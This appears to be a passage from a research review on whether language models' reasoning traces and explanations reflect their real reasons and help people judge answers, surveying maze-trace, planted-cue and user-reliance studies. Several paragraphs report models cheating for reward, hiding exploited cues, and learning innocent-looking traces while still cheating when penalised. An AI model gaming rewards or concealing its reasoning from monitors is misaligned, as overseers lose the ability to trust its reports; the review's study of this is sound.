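Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues' best evidence comes from the maze experiments in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained small models from scratch to find a path through a grid. Each training example included a trace listing the squares that a standard search algorithm had explored, so a program could check every step of the traces the models later wrote. For a second set of models, they shuffled the traces so that each maze came with a trace from an unrelated maze.

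The shuffled traces worked about as well as the real ones. On one type of maze, models solved 79.9% after training with real traces, 83.3% with shuffled traces, and 10% without traces. With another type of training maze, however, shuffling unexpectedly improved results on some unfamiliar mazes, from 62.1% solved to 95.4%. None of the traces that these models wrote before their correct solutions was valid for the maze they were solving.

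Further training that rewarded correct solutions didn't reliably improve the traces either. One model went from solving 56% of its mazes to 89%, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. In another model, that share stayed at around 98%. A single illegal step was enough to make a whole trace invalid.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, found a similarly loose connection between reasoning traces and answers when models answered questions about short texts. They trained two small models on traces that identified either the right or the wrong type of question and supporting fact, always followed by the right answer. Training on wrong traces led to better answers than training on right ones on one dataset and worse answers on another, and on a third the two models differed. The paper concludes from a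 statistical test that correct traces and correct answers are independent, but the test only failed to detect a connection. In a separate 100-person study, participants rated DeepSeek-R1's traces the least interpretable of four kinds, although training on them generally produced the most accurate models.

These experiments show that a trace can improve a model's answers without meaning what it appears to mean, but they don't establish that this is common in commercial models, which learn from ordinary language rather than shuffled search records. In Lanham's television problem, when 24% was changed to 20%, the rest of the calculation changed to match the new number.

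Other researchers take a position between the two. *State over Tokens* (2025) compares a trace to a computer's working memory because it carries a calculation from one step to the next, whether or not the text also makes sense as English. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports this for arithmetic. Performance depended mainly on the intermediate results, and removing every word from the traces to leave only numbers and symbols had little effect.

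This helps explain why traces may be most informative on difficult tasks. If a model can't solve a problem in one pass, it has to write down the intermediate results it needs, and a reader can then see them. Barez and colleagues are otherwise sceptical of traces but accept that they can reveal misconduct that takes planning. Their example is a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which traces showed models cheating on their tasks to earn rewards.

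### Training for accurate self-reports

Training can make explanations more faithful, but the evidence is mixed. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned planted cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same training in reasoning. That training rewards good answers, so any improvement in self-reports was a side effect. Chen and colleagues found that with more training of this kind, faithfulness rose only modestly and then levelled off. When models learned to exploit planted cues for a reward, they mentioned the cues in their traces less than 2% of the time.

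Other researchers train models directly to report accurately on themselves. Mayne and colleagues argue that models can learn to put internal information into words more accurately, citing several studies, including work by Binder and colleagues on introspection and by Joglekar and colleagues on training models to confess. They think this might carry over to explanations, and suggest rewarding models for explanations that make their behaviour easier to predict.

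It isn't clear how widely such training generalises. Turpin and colleagues later trained models to mention when they were exploiting a flaw in their rewards, but Zaman and Srivastava point out that the test cases closely resembled the training cases. A model could learn to mention professors and answer keys without becoming more likely to mention a postcode. Baker and colleagues found that models penalised for suspicious traces can learn to write innocent-looking ones while continuing to cheat.

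### When stated reasons are more faithful

Traces tend to influence answers more when the task is hard to do without them. Lanham and colleagues found that answers to addition problems depended less on the trace when the sums were easier. On most tasks, larger models also depended less on their traces, probably because they could do the tasks without them. But size is a poor guide to whether an explanation is accurate. Young found almost no relationship between size and how often traces acknowledged a cue. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size among the smallest models, but not consistently beyond that.

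How often models acknowledge an influence depends on the kind of influence too. The models Young tested acknowledged answer keys and graders more often than they acknowledged a professor's opinion or their own supposed earlier answers. In Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A loan model might therefore be least likely to mention an influence that looks like ordinary, useful information, such as a postcode.

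In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, explanations were also much better at predicting some judgements than others, with an average gain of 43% for diagnosing diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Gains also tended to be higher when the model expressed more confidence in its answer. When the model predicted income, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make badly misleading explanations more likely. This result is more encouraging than the religion case, but it covers only the characteristics in one set of census records.

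Models usually disclose more in the trace than in the answer that follows it. When Young searched for words related to the cue, they appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. These figures count mentions, which *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) distinguishes from faithfulness, so they probably overstate how often either text gave the cue as a reason. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had one of the widest gaps, mentioning the cue in 93% of its traces and in none of its final answers. A loan officer who sees only the final answer could therefore miss an influence that the model mentioned in its trace.

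## Do language models' explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

An explanation that leaves out what produced an answer could still help people judge that answer, if models explain right answers visibly differently from wrong ones. In an early test of this on fact-checking, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with search engines as aids for 80 crowdworkers checking claims. People relied too heavily on the model when its explanation was wrong. The researchers concluded that explanations might not reliably replace reading the passages a search had found, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. With only 16 people in each condition, the experiment was too small to measure these effects precisely.

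### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right on four and wrong on four. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. To get the explanations, they gave ChatGPT the right answer and, separately, the wrong one, and asked it why each was correct.

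Some answers also came with links to three sources. These are the shares of participants who gave the same answer as the chatbot, with the discrimination they imply:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

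The experiment offers no good evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Without any help, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions on which intuition tends to mislead. Explanations made people more likely to accept both kinds of answer. The increase was larger for right answers, which improved discrimination by 6.4 points, but the margin of error was roughly 9 points either way. When sources were already on the screen, adding an explanation increased acceptance of wrong answers slightly more than of right ones.

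Explanations also made participants less likely to write a follow-up question they would like to ask. Adding an explanation to the answer cut the share who wrote one from 71% to 28% when the answer was right, and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong. In real use, some of the questions people didn't ask about wrong answers might have exposed the mistake.

Sources worked better, improving discrimination between right and wrong answers by about 16 points compared with the answer alone, even though people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened one. When the chatbot was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Part of that gap may be because careful people are more likely to open links. The sources were also relevant and generally accurate, which users can't count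 on elsewhere.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the model wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. This supports Lee and See's prediction that visible conflicts reduce trust, but the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

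### Length and stated confidence

Most readers can't check every claim in an explanation, so they may judge it by how thorough or confident it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied both cues in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). According to UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work, 301 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions, ranging from high-school to professional level, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

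People who saw the model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy and were poor at judging which answers were likely to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This fits Lee and See's view that concrete detail raises trust whether or not the machine is trustworthy.

Steyvers and colleagues then changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and people's confidence rose and fell accordingly. The researchers report that the new wording brought people's confidence in the answers closer to the model's own. It also narrowed the gap between how well people and the model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

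These phrases help because they vary with reliability, like the brightness in Montgomery and Sorkin's experiment, even though they don't explain how the model reached an answer. Expressing a model's internal confidence wouldn't help if that confidence had little to do with the model's accuracy.

Confident wording can persuade people even when it is unrelated to reliability. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people six factual questions, each with a model's answer and step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither, and the researchers assigned these endings regardless of the reasoning's quality. People accepted 96% of answers with the confident sentence, 91% with neither and 84% with the doubtful one.

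That 12-point difference was larger than the effect of a factual or logical error in the reasoning, which reduced acceptance from 94% to 86%. The answers appear to have been right in both cases. In the paper's example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the flawed reasoning starts by placing the city in California. Anyone who rejected the answer because of that mistake would have turned down a correct one. The experiment therefore shows that people react to bad reasoning, but it can't show whether reasoning helps them catch wrong answers.

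### Science problems that people can't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't easily check an answer. The researchers recruited high-school graduates, about 25 for each of five conditions, and gave each person eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose answers from DeepSeek-R1 so that half were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each accurate judgement.

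One group saw only the answers. A second also saw DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning traces, and a third saw another model's summaries of those traces. The other two groups saw post-hoc explanations by DeepSeek-V3, which either argued that the answer was correct (one-sided) or gave reasons for and against it (two-sided).

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
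| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the paper's data, people who saw traces told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided explanations. Compared with the answer-only group, the trace group accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. These results fit badly with the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If traces had merely persuaded people, the trace group should have accepted more wrong answers too.

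In the study by Palod and colleagues, two-sided explanations and summaries both led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though the summaries had smaller effects. Palod and colleagues write that only two-sided explanations did both. They define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided explanations, although they write that traces and one-sided explanations increased it.

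People accepted about 65% of answers overall when shown traces, and about 57% when shown either two-sided explanations or no explanation. The two-sided group's acceptance rate was about 7 percentage points lower than the trace group's for both wrong and right answers. That lower rate would be better if accepting a wrong answer did more harm than rejecting a right one.

### How much of this could be chance?

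Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so chance could have moved these figures a good deal. If every judgement is independent, the standard error of discrimination is

√(R(1 − R)/n + W(1 − W)/n)

where R and W are the two acceptance rates and n is the number of judgements of each kind. For the traces, this is √(0.75 × 0.25/100 + 0.54 × 0.46/100), or about 6.6 points. For the answer-only group it is about 7.1 points.

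The advantage of traces over the answer alone was 14.8 points, with a standard error of about 9.7. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 34 points, which includes zero. The interval for two-sided explanations is nearly the same. Traces and two-sided explanations differed by 0.2 points, give or take 19, so either could be considerably better than the other.

These estimates are rough because each person made eight judgements and four of the problems were the same for everyone. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons. The results are therefore weak evidence that any of the explanations helped, and they give no reason to prefer two-sided explanations to traces for telling right answers from wrong ones.

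### Helpful explanations and familiar problems

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of one-sided explanations and 56.5% of traces. If people could recognise faithfulness, one would expect them to say yes more often for traces, because only the trace could have influenced DeepSeek-R1's answer. A different model wrote the one-sided explanation afterwards.

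The published percentages show that when people found a trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. The model was also right less often when people found its trace unhelpful (44%, compared with 55% when they found it helpful).

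Participants may have become suspicious of an answer when they noticed its trace getting muddled. If so, the traces were informative partly because some were unconvincing, and a summary that tidied them up would remove a useful warning. But participants rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

The benefit of an explanation also seemed to depend on what people knew. People who said they couldn't solve a problem made accurate judgements 46.7% of the time with the answer alone, 58.9% with traces and 56.7% with two-sided explanations. Those who said they knew the solution immediately were accurate 80% of the time with the answer alone and less often with every kind of explanation. Few people claimed to know a solution, so the second result in particular could easily be chance. Still, it is plausible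 that an explanation distracts someone who could have relied on her own solution.

### Displayed reasoning in larger and more varied tests

A larger experiment found that showing people a model's reasoning did not help them solve problems. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems like those in the US law school admission test, with a model that was right on half of them. One group saw only the model's answers, another also saw summaries of its reasoning, and a third also saw its full reasoning traces. The researchers had predicted that any form of reasoning would improve people's performance. Summaries raised trust and made the system more pleasant to use, but people who saw them solved no more problems than people who saw only the answers. People who saw full traces did worse. All three groups overestimated their own performance,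 and the group with full traces did so the most.

The result for summaries is more reliable, because GPT-5 produced both the summaries and the answers in the comparison group. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, because GPT-5's aren't available. The researchers chose problems on which both models did equally well, so worse answers can't explain the drop. But people who saw full traces also had to press a button to reveal the model's answer, and some may have decided without seeing it. The drop could come from that extra step or from the way gpt-oss-20b writes.

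The experiment also measured something slightly different from Palod and colleagues' study, because participants had to solve each problem. On a multiple-choice test, a person can correctly reject the model's answer and still choose another wrong one, so an explanation could help people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones without improving their final scores.

How a model sets out its reasoning may affect whether people can check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to look for errors in GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The reasoning came in six formats, including ordinary step-by-step reasoning and one in which the model wrote a plan before carrying it out. The researchers planted a mistake in some of it and left the rest correct.

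People located 95.5% of the planted mistakes with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 57.1% with the plan. They wrongly saw a mistake in correct reasoning 7.7% of the time with the step-by-step format and 19.2% of the time with the plan. The plan was still the most popular format, chosen by 26% of participants, compared with 22% for step-by-step reasoning.

These groups were very small. The false-alarm rates probably amount to 2 and 5 mistaken reports out of 26, and the difference in popularity to two people. The difference in locating mistakes is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. It suggests that designers shouldn't choose a format by asking users which one they like. However, the experiment doesn't show how often people would accept wrong answers, because it used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly.

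### When people know something the model doesn't

A loan officer may know from meeting an applicant that he is about to lose his job, which isn't on the form. A good explanation should help her see that the model hasn't taken this into account. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested a similar situation with 752 people who acted as hiring managers.

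Participants judged 40 job candidates. For the first 20, they and the AI system both had ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. A formula that used all three ratings determined which candidates were worth hiring. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first half and less accurate in the second. Participants made a decision about each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation, then decided again.

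Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning. In the first half, the long version raised agreement with the AI from 88.7% to 90.7%. In the second half, when people had better information than the AI, it raised agreement from 77.3% to 81.7%. The long version had more influence when people had more reason to overrule the AI.

Knowing the candidates' personality fit improved people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points if they saw no reasoning and by 15.0 points if they saw the long version. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to use their own knowledge less. Part of the difference may instead arise because people who saw reasoning were already slightly more accurate in the first half and so had less room to improve. But their higher agreement with the AI in the second half is harder to dismiss, since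 everyone knew that the AI lacked a rating that mattered.

The AI's stated reasoning could have accurately described how it weighed education and experience and still led people to give too little weight to personality. An explanation directs attention to what the system considered, so people may neglect what it couldn't consider.

### The task, the user and the share of wrong answers

The experiments' results differ less than their conclusions. In Kim and colleagues' study, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong ones by 4.6 points. In Palod and colleagues' study, a one-sided explanation raised them by 13.6 and 3.8 points. In both studies, people became more willing to accept answers in general. The larger increases for right answers hint that people also became slightly better at choosing which answers to accept, but neither study was precise enough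 to confirm this.

Some of the remaining differences probably come from the task. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually comes from a faulty step, and a reader with some training may find that step or at least sense that the argument is flawed. A false statement about the human body or the population of Brazil looks much like a true one. Readers can catch it only if it conflicts with something else, such as another sentence in the explanation or a source.

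The studies also differed in how the explanations for wrong answers were produced. Kim and colleagues chose a wrong answer and asked ChatGPT to defend it, so ChatGPT made the best case it could. DeepSeek-R1's traces recorded its unsuccessful attempts to solve a problem, which could contain signs of a mistake. This may be why traces did relatively well with the science problems. It wouldn't explain the poor results for full traces on the logic problems, but those results are hard to interpret because of the differences between the conditions in that experiment.

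Explanations should be most useful to people who can't produce the answer but can recognise a mistake. Palod and colleagues recruited participants they expected to fit that description. People who know nothing about a subject may be unable to spot a bad explanation, and people who already know the answer don't need an explanation. Chen and colleagues' participants knew more than the AI about one important thing, and for them the extra persuasion did harm.

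The findings on explanation length also seem to conflict. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident, but agreement in the hiring experiment was almost the same with short and long reasoning (81.3% and 81.7% in the second half). Confidence ratings can register smaller changes than a choice between hiring and rejecting. The short reasoning also contained a complete argument for the recommendation, so the extra text may have added little.

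The model was wrong half the time in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, Palod and colleagues, and Fernandes and colleagues. By the formula for the invented loan officers, accepting more answers at that error rate does not by itself change the accuracy of people's yes-or-no judgements, so any improvement must come from telling right answers from wrong ones better. Palod and colleagues chose that rate because every kind of explanation would appear to work well with a nearly perfect model.

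Models are typically right more often than that in ordinary use. Suppose the participants in the science experiment had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, but the model had been right 90% of the time. They would have judged 72% of answers correctly with traces, 66% with two-sided explanations and 59% with the answer alone. Traces would have done better than two-sided explanations simply because they made people more accepting. If the model had been right only 30% of the time, participants would have judged 57% of answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 55% with traces.

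People who accepted every answer from the 90% model would do better than any of these groups. People treated ChatGPT roughly this way in a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 participants used it freely to answer factual and mathematical questions. Their final answers agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right, and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. Accepting everything would produce good average results with a reliable model, but it would not protect people when the model was wrong.

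### When an explanation adds information

Explanations are often as fluent, long and confident for wrong answers as for right ones, so these qualities make people more likely to accept both. Wording tied to the model's internal confidence does differ between right and wrong answers, and a reasoning trace may too, if it becomes muddled when the model can't solve a problem.

Two-sided explanations may work in a similar way. In the paper's published example, the model had correctly evaluated an integral, and the case against its answer consisted mostly of mistakes someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A case against a wrong answer could point to a mistake the model actually made. Readers could then treat the specificity of the objections as a clue to whether the answer is right. But if the model can't find its own mistake, its objections to a wrong answer may be just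 as vague as its objections to a right one.

A difference between the explanations for right and wrong answers helps only if people notice it and act on it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. Someone who rejected only the answers with contradictory explanations would have accepted every right answer and 75% of the wrong ones. Participants who saw explanations without sources instead accepted wrong answers 4.6 percentage points more often than right ones. They accepted nearly 70% of the answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. In one case, they needed only to compare two numbers in a short paragraph to see that Brazil has about half of South America's population.

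## Can users notice when a model's stated reasons are not its real ones?

The chatbot's explanation about Brazil visibly contradicted itself, but when a model states a reason that isn't its real one, users usually see nothing wrong. A mismatch can lower trust only if people notice it, and for that they need separate evidence about the system. Pedestrians who saw a false light could check it against the car's movement, but someone using a language model often has only the message.

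### The missing second signal

Suppose a bank tests two loan models, one that decides mainly on income and one that decides mainly on postcode. Both recommend refusing the same applicant and give low income as the reason. That explanation is faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second. A loan officer who handles only this application would see the same output from either model, so she couldn't tell which one produced it, and the explanation's faithfulness couldn't affect her decision.

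Real explanations are rarely so perfectly matched, and a reader may notice something odd in an unfaithful one, but such clues are probably scarce. The officer can't inspect the computation, and the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, so their agreement is weak evidence for either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model explains its answers through the same process that produces them, without access to information about that process. This may be slightly overstated, since Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour a little better than another model's explanations did.

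Training can make the problem worse. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their responses. The raters can't see the model's computation either, so they can reward an explanation for being convincing but not for being faithful. For example, if raters penalise a model for mentioning race, it may learn to leave race out of its explanations while still using it in its decisions. Mayne and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models are less faithful on subjects where training gives them an incentive to misrepresent their reasoning.

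### When more evidence appears

Users can get a second signal by seeing how the model behaves in other cases. The most direct way is to resubmit the form with one input changed, but the officer would only think to change the postcode if she already suspected it.

Noticing a pattern across decisions takes much longer. In the religion case, approval rates differed by 3.7 percentage points. If a model approved about half of all applications, a loan officer would need nearly 2,900 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, even if the groups were otherwise alike. Arcuschin and colleagues could detect it with 2,500 applications because they compared two versions of each one, while a loan officer sees only one version.

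Contradictions between answers can reveal a problem faster. If a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, the user can see that something is wrong without knowing any geography. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that models have systematic biases that their reasoning doesn't mention, even on naturally worded questions. It concludes that a reasoning trace is often more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a good one.

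Sometimes a model's reasoning contradicts its answer within a single response. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) reports that in many unfaithful traces, the model reasoned accurately towards the right answer and then gave a different one. Anyone who read the whole trace could notice this. But in a large fraction of the unfaithful traces, the model argued coherently for the answer it gave, so a reader would find no such contradiction.

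### Finding the steps that mattered

A reasoning trace gives users more to examine than a short explanation does, but they may misjudge which parts of it mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed one sentence at a time from traces that two models had written for school mathematics problems, then had the model rewrite a later sentence. They counted the removed sentence as having mattered if the rewritten one had a different meaning.

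Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four sentences had mattered. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. People who took longer, had a scientific background or knew about reasoning traces did no better. On questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

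In one trace, about a runner's training, the model wrote that each sprint was 60 metres. The sentence that mattered for this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the one giving the distance. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began to plan its calculation instead. The test measured changes in the next sentence, not in the final answer, so it shows that people are poor at predicting how a model's text will develop, but is weaker evidence that they couldn't identify what decided an answer. Scores were 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3.

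In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 participants to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves on a graph. Highlighting showed which stretch of each curve had supposedly determined the classification. For one group, it covered all of the stretch the AI actually used, and for the others it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of it. Everyone practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's decision after each prediction, and then made 20 predictions without feedback.

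| Highlighting on the right stretch | AI's decisions predicted correctly | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

When 85% of the highlighting was in the right place, people correctly predicted 62.5% of the AI's decisions, which wasn't clearly different from the result with perfect highlighting. The people with the least accurate highlighting had seen that about half their practice predictions were wrong, but more than a third still said they understood the AI. The feedback may have made some of them doubtful, since fewer claimed to understand the AI than in the group with accurate highlighting. The experiment didn't measure whether they would have followed the AI's advice.

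### Explanations that were false on purpose

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested whether people trust an unfaithful explanation less when it is written in ordinary language. Ninety-nine participants imagined they were reporters and judged headlines suggested by GPT-3.5. The suggestions came in 11 styles, some of which included explanations.

To produce unfaithful explanations, the researchers told the model to give a completely false explanation of its reasoning. In some of the other styles, the model also saw similar texts by the same author. In the unfaithful versions of these styles, it saw randomly chosen texts instead and gave a false explanation that referred to them.

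When participants rated the suggestions one at a time, they trusted them all about equally, giving average scores close to 4 out of 5. The differences between explanation styles were well within what chance could produce (p = 0.60). When participants ranked the suggestions side by side by trust, they placed those with deliberately false explanations below those with ordinary ones, but above a response that gave no reason and only claimed to have considered the matter deeply.

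People may therefore need a comparison to notice a difference, and a user who asks one chatbot one question has nothing to compare. But it isn't clear that participants noticed unfaithfulness. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed, without measuring it, that the ordinary explanations reflected the model's real reasoning. Asking for a false explanation may also produce a less plausible one, and people may have ranked it lower for that reason. The separate ratings are limited evidence that people couldn't tell the difference, because most were near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear. The experiment couldn't measure appropriate reliance, because a headline has no single right answer.

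### Persuasive reasons for wrong verdicts

A second kind of deceptive explanation gives reasons for believing something false. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI verdict, with or without an explanation, and could revise their rating. GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing the phrase "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" for each headline. An explanation counted as deceptive if it supported the wrong verdict.

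A wrong verdict from the AI moved people's beliefs in the wrong direction even without an explanation. Adding an explanation moved them further, by an estimated 0.32 points for false headlines and 0.72 points for true ones. When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the verdict didn't follow logically from the explanation than if it did. For true headlines, logical validity made no detectable difference.

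People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines after reading deceptive explanations. Lee and See's account suggests that confident people would respond less to such explanations. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a deceptive explanation may have made some of them feel better informed.

The paper also reports that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, and suggests novelty and emotional content as possible reasons. A simpler possible reason is that deceptive explanations had more room to change people's ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 on a 1-to-5 scale can move up by only one point but down by three. If people's first judgements were mostly right, deceptive explanations could change them more without being better arguments.

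These explanations were deceptive about the news, not about the AI's computation. GPT-3 wrote both the honest and the deceptive ones to justify verdicts the researchers had supplied, so neither kind described how an AI had reached its verdict. The experiment shows that people can believe persuasive reasons for wrong answers, but not whether faithful reasons would have prevented this.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

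In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation, a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

The researchers had GPT-4V write sound reasoning and then introduced errors into some of it. They created omissions by removing a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothing over the gap. They created contradictions by reversing a claim so that it conflicted with the rest, and hallucinations by adding a plausible detail that wasn't in the picture or the description.

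| | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust was closely related to agreement with the verdict (r = 0.82). People who missed an error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, almost as high as those who had read sound reasoning, while people who reported an error gave it 1.99. Noticing an error may have lowered their trust, but some people may instead have reported one because they disliked the verdict.

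The results for right and wrong verdicts support that possibility. The researchers counted a verdict as wrong if it disagreed with the dataset's label. When the reasoning was sound, 4% of people reported an error if the verdict was right and 27% if it was wrong. When the reasoning was contradictory, the figures were 55% and 82%. Contradictions therefore raised error reports by 51 points with a right verdict and 55 with a wrong one. A wrong verdict made people more suspicious in general but hardly better at telling contradictory reasoning from sound reasoning. Omissions raised error reports by 27 points with a right verdict and 21 with a wrong one.

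Of these errors, omissions are the most like an undisclosed cue. In the planted-cue tests, a model could follow a professor's opinion and then give only medical reasons for its answer. Those reasons might all be true and consistent, so a reader would find no false or contradictory sentence.

The 39.4% in this experiment probably overstates how often people would notice an undisclosed cue. Removing a necessary sentence leaves a gap in the argument, but a model that doesn't mention the professor can still write a complete argument for the professor's answer. Park and colleagues also asked participants whether there was an error, and ordinary users have no particular reason to look for one.

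Looking harder for omissions can also create false alarms. Park and colleagues had a language model check the same kinds of reasoning. When they prompted it to look specifically for omissions, it found 90% of them but also reported errors in half of the examples with sound reasoning.

Flawed reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful, however. If a loan model refused an applicant because it miscalculated their debt ratio, an explanation that included the mistake would be faithful. But if the model refused them because of their postcode, even a flawless argument about income would be unfaithful. Park and colleagues checked the unedited reasoning for accuracy and logic, but not for whether it had produced the verdict. They then edited the text to introduce errors, so their experiment measured how well people find faults in an argument, not how well they detect an explanation that misstates how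 the model reached its verdict.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the faithfulness of language models' explanations separately from the correctness of their answers and then measured reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared advice with and without explanations, and Palod and colleagues compared several types of explanation, but neither varied faithfulness. Papenmeier and colleagues varied both faithfulness and accuracy, but their explanations were only highlighted words. Baer and colleagues' simulated AI was always right, so they suggest that future work vary faithfulness and correctness separately.

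The closest experiment with written explanations is *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), in which 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays. An AI suggested a finding for each X-ray and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw its suggestions with no explanation, a written explanation, a heatmap of the image, or both kinds of explanation. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct.

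When the AI was wrong but its written explanation was in the more accurate half, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. True statements about an X-ray can apparently make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. But the researchers distinguish an explanation's medical correctness from its faithfulness, and they varied only correctness. An explanation could correctly describe a shadow on the lung that did not influence the AI's suggestion.

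Researchers could test the effect of faithfulness by building two equally accurate loan models, one that decides mainly on income and one that decides mainly on time in the current job. Both reasons sound sensible, and the researchers would know which one each model used. They could then pair each model with explanations about income and with explanations about time in the job. Each kind of explanation would be faithful for one model and unfaithful for the other, so a difference in wording couldn't account for the result.

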